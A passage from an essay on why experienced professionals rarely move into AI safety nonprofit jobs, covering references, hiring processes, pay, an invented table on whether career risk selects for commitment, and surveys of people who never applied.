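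In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 hiring managers said they had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Some of these people may be harder to find than machine-learning engineers. For a nonprofit whose biggest problem is finding a chief of staff, longer grants might help, but the reasons machine-learning practitioners stay away would matter less.

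#### References and "context"

According to MATS Research, organisations trust a recommendation from someone they know who has worked with the candidate more than they trust credentials, interviews or publications. Experienced outsiders usually don't have such a recommendation. Ben West, who hires generalists, said in the replies to Marais that asking people he knows for referrals works well but means he doesn't hire from outside his circle.

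Employers also want familiarity with the field's ideas, organisations and people, which gergo (2025) calls "context" in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, similarly wrote in the discussion of *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that applicants often have great credentials but lack the context or the exact skills a role needs.

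The 2026 interviews suggest that employers sometimes test for the wrong thing. Five people involved in hiring described questions that tested whether candidates had attended certain events, joined certain programmes or learned certain vocabulary. Nine candidates said they didn't know what employers wanted. Some people in the field think a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks for most generalist jobs, while professional judgment takes years to develop. If so, employers could hire for judgment and teach the rest. This would work less well for research leaders, who need to know which problems are worth studying.

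Hiring practices can also make the field riskier to enter. A fellowship is one of the best ways to earn a trusted reference, but it usually lasts a few months. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to ask an established professional to quit a job and take a massive pay cut for a three-month programme with no promise of work afterwards. Even if a nonprofit had three years of funding and a permanent post to fill, an engineer would still have to leave a secure job to become a plausible candidate.

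#### Slow hiring and too few openings

One senior professional in the 2026 interviews went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Candidates who already have a job can wait eight months, though they may lose interest, but someone who has just been laid off and has four months of savings would run out of money halfway through.

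Barnes also pointed out that organisations may believe the field needs more people without having the managers to take them on. 80,000 Hours listed more than 300 AI safety roles in September 2025, but many may have been at companies or in government, or have required skills that engineers don't have. A lack of openings explains rejections better than it explains a lack of applicants, unless people hear about the odds and don't apply, which is roughly what Green seems to have done.

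#### Pay and the AI companies

Few of these accounts mention low pay as the main obstacle, although in the earlier household calculations the pay gap usually cost far more than the risk of losing the job. People who care a lot about pay probably drop out before they spend six months volunteering or agree to an interview about entering the field, which may explain the difference. *A proposed strategy* didn't solve the problems of pay and a lack of remote jobs, its author told one reader.

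Practitioners can also work on AI safety without joining a nonprofit. When someone with a family asked about moving into the field, a commenter recommended Anthropic because its pay would support them all and leave money to save. The Apollo founder thought that many people capable of leading research were already at the big AI companies, where they had more computing power, strong colleagues and high salaries. Someone who takes such a job may have avoided nonprofits because of the risk, the pay or the smaller computing budget, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

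### Does risk select for commitment?

Some people think it is useful that AI safety careers are risky. One commenter on *A proposed strategy* suggested that the difficulty of entering the field might be good because it filters for committed people. Commitment matters to a nonprofit that can't match company salaries, because a less committed engineer may leave for a better offer after being trained. Some people worry that fellowships could prepare researchers for jobs at companies that give safety little attention.

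The commenter then conceded that family commitments would stop some people, however dedicated they were. Alston asked whether the system selected for people who could get through a long period of uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most. Marais replied that this might be partly appropriate in a field that depends on a few donors, since people who can't cope with uncertainty may not last there.

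Both sides can be right. In this invented example, 400 qualified people are divided into four groups of 100 by whether they are strongly committed and whether they have enough savings to get through a long gap in pay. The table shows how many people in each group accept a risky career change.

| | Strongly committed | Less committed |
|---|---|---|
| With savings | 80 | 30 |
| Without savings | 20 | 10 |

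Of the 140 who accept, 100 (71%) are strongly committed, compared with 50% at the start, so the risk selects for commitment. But it selects even more strongly for savings, which 110 of the 140 have. The field also loses 100 strongly committed people, 80 of whom have no savings.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many suitable people the field has. An employer with 670 applicants can lose many committed ones and still fill the role, but an employer trying to find its first experienced engineer can't. The filter may also be unnecessary, because anyone who gives up $70,000 a year to join a nonprofit has already shown some commitment. *A proposed strategy* similarly argues that people who don't care about the work are unlikely to make a decision as big as leaving an established career.

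Commitment may not matter much for some jobs. One person replying to Marais could see why a technical fellowship would want commitment, but thought a web designer or HR manager was unlikely to leave to help build more powerful AI. Another reason to want committed staff is that they will understand the field and stay when offered a better-paid job.

### The people who never applied

Nearly everyone quoted so far had tried to enter the field, already worked in it or was hiring for it. These accounts leave out people whom job insecurity deterred from applying, such as an engineer with a mortgage who decided against a one-year grant. A few surveys and outreach projects have come closer to reaching such people.

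In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked "Why not work on AI safety?" in a survey. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that people in industry were more concerned about funding than academics were. This fits the common explanation that people in industry had more pay to give up. But respondents concerned about funding could have feared that a job would end or not known who would pay for a first project. One of the organisers estimated that about half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so they were already interested in the subject.

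A year later, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen because they had submitted papers to large machine-learning conferences. Only about 40% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Of the 55 who answered whether they would like to work on it, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need more knowledge, a more specific research question, or some incentive. The others mostly said it wasn't their problem, they had other interests and skills, or they wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

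Job insecurity isn't among the main reasons in the published summary. But Gates was asking about a research subject, and a professor can change subjects without changing jobs. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and many more researchers will have heard of alignment since. Even so, the interviews suggest that lack of interest or knowledge kept many people out before they had any reason to think about grants.

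In May 2026, a former Google employee posted an appeal on LinkedIn to laid-off technology workers, and 27 people booked calls. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes the 11 or so calls that took place. The former employee had expected to advise people who were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI, but spent many of the calls explaining what AI safety was. One caller with a strong data science background said money was no longer the most important thing, but wasn't sure how to present that experience to employers in a new field.

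These people had already lost their company jobs, so fear of giving up a secure job couldn't have kept them out. Some may still have wanted their next job to be more secure. But before they could judge whether a nonprofit job was secure, they had to know that such jobs existed and that someone with their skills could do them.

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, polled 139 professionals with AI safety and policy expertise about working at the Australian government's planned AI Safety Institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that they were attracted by the chance to do bold new work with global impact, but warned that too much red tape could keep the best people away. Government jobs tend to be fairly secure, so the poll can't show how much insecurity matters at nonprofits, but it does show that a secure employer can put people off for other reasons.

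In its calls with experienced practitioners, Arkose was well placed to ask why some of them went no further, but its published results don't include the reasons. *Aspiring Jr. AI safety researchers* (carolinaollive, 2024) did ask people what was stopping them, but its survey was for juniors.

A useful survey would use a random sample of engineers at technology companies, not readers of AI safety forums. The first questions would cover whether they had heard of any AI safety nonprofits and what would stop them working at one, without mentioning job security. Later questions would cover how long they thought the funding lasted and how often funders renewed it. Like the Oslo students, respondents could also choose between imaginary jobs, which would differ in salary, length of funding and number of funders. If 20% of engineers would name insecurity as their main reason for not working at a nonprofit,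 the result from a random sample of 400 would normally be within about four percentage points of that figure.
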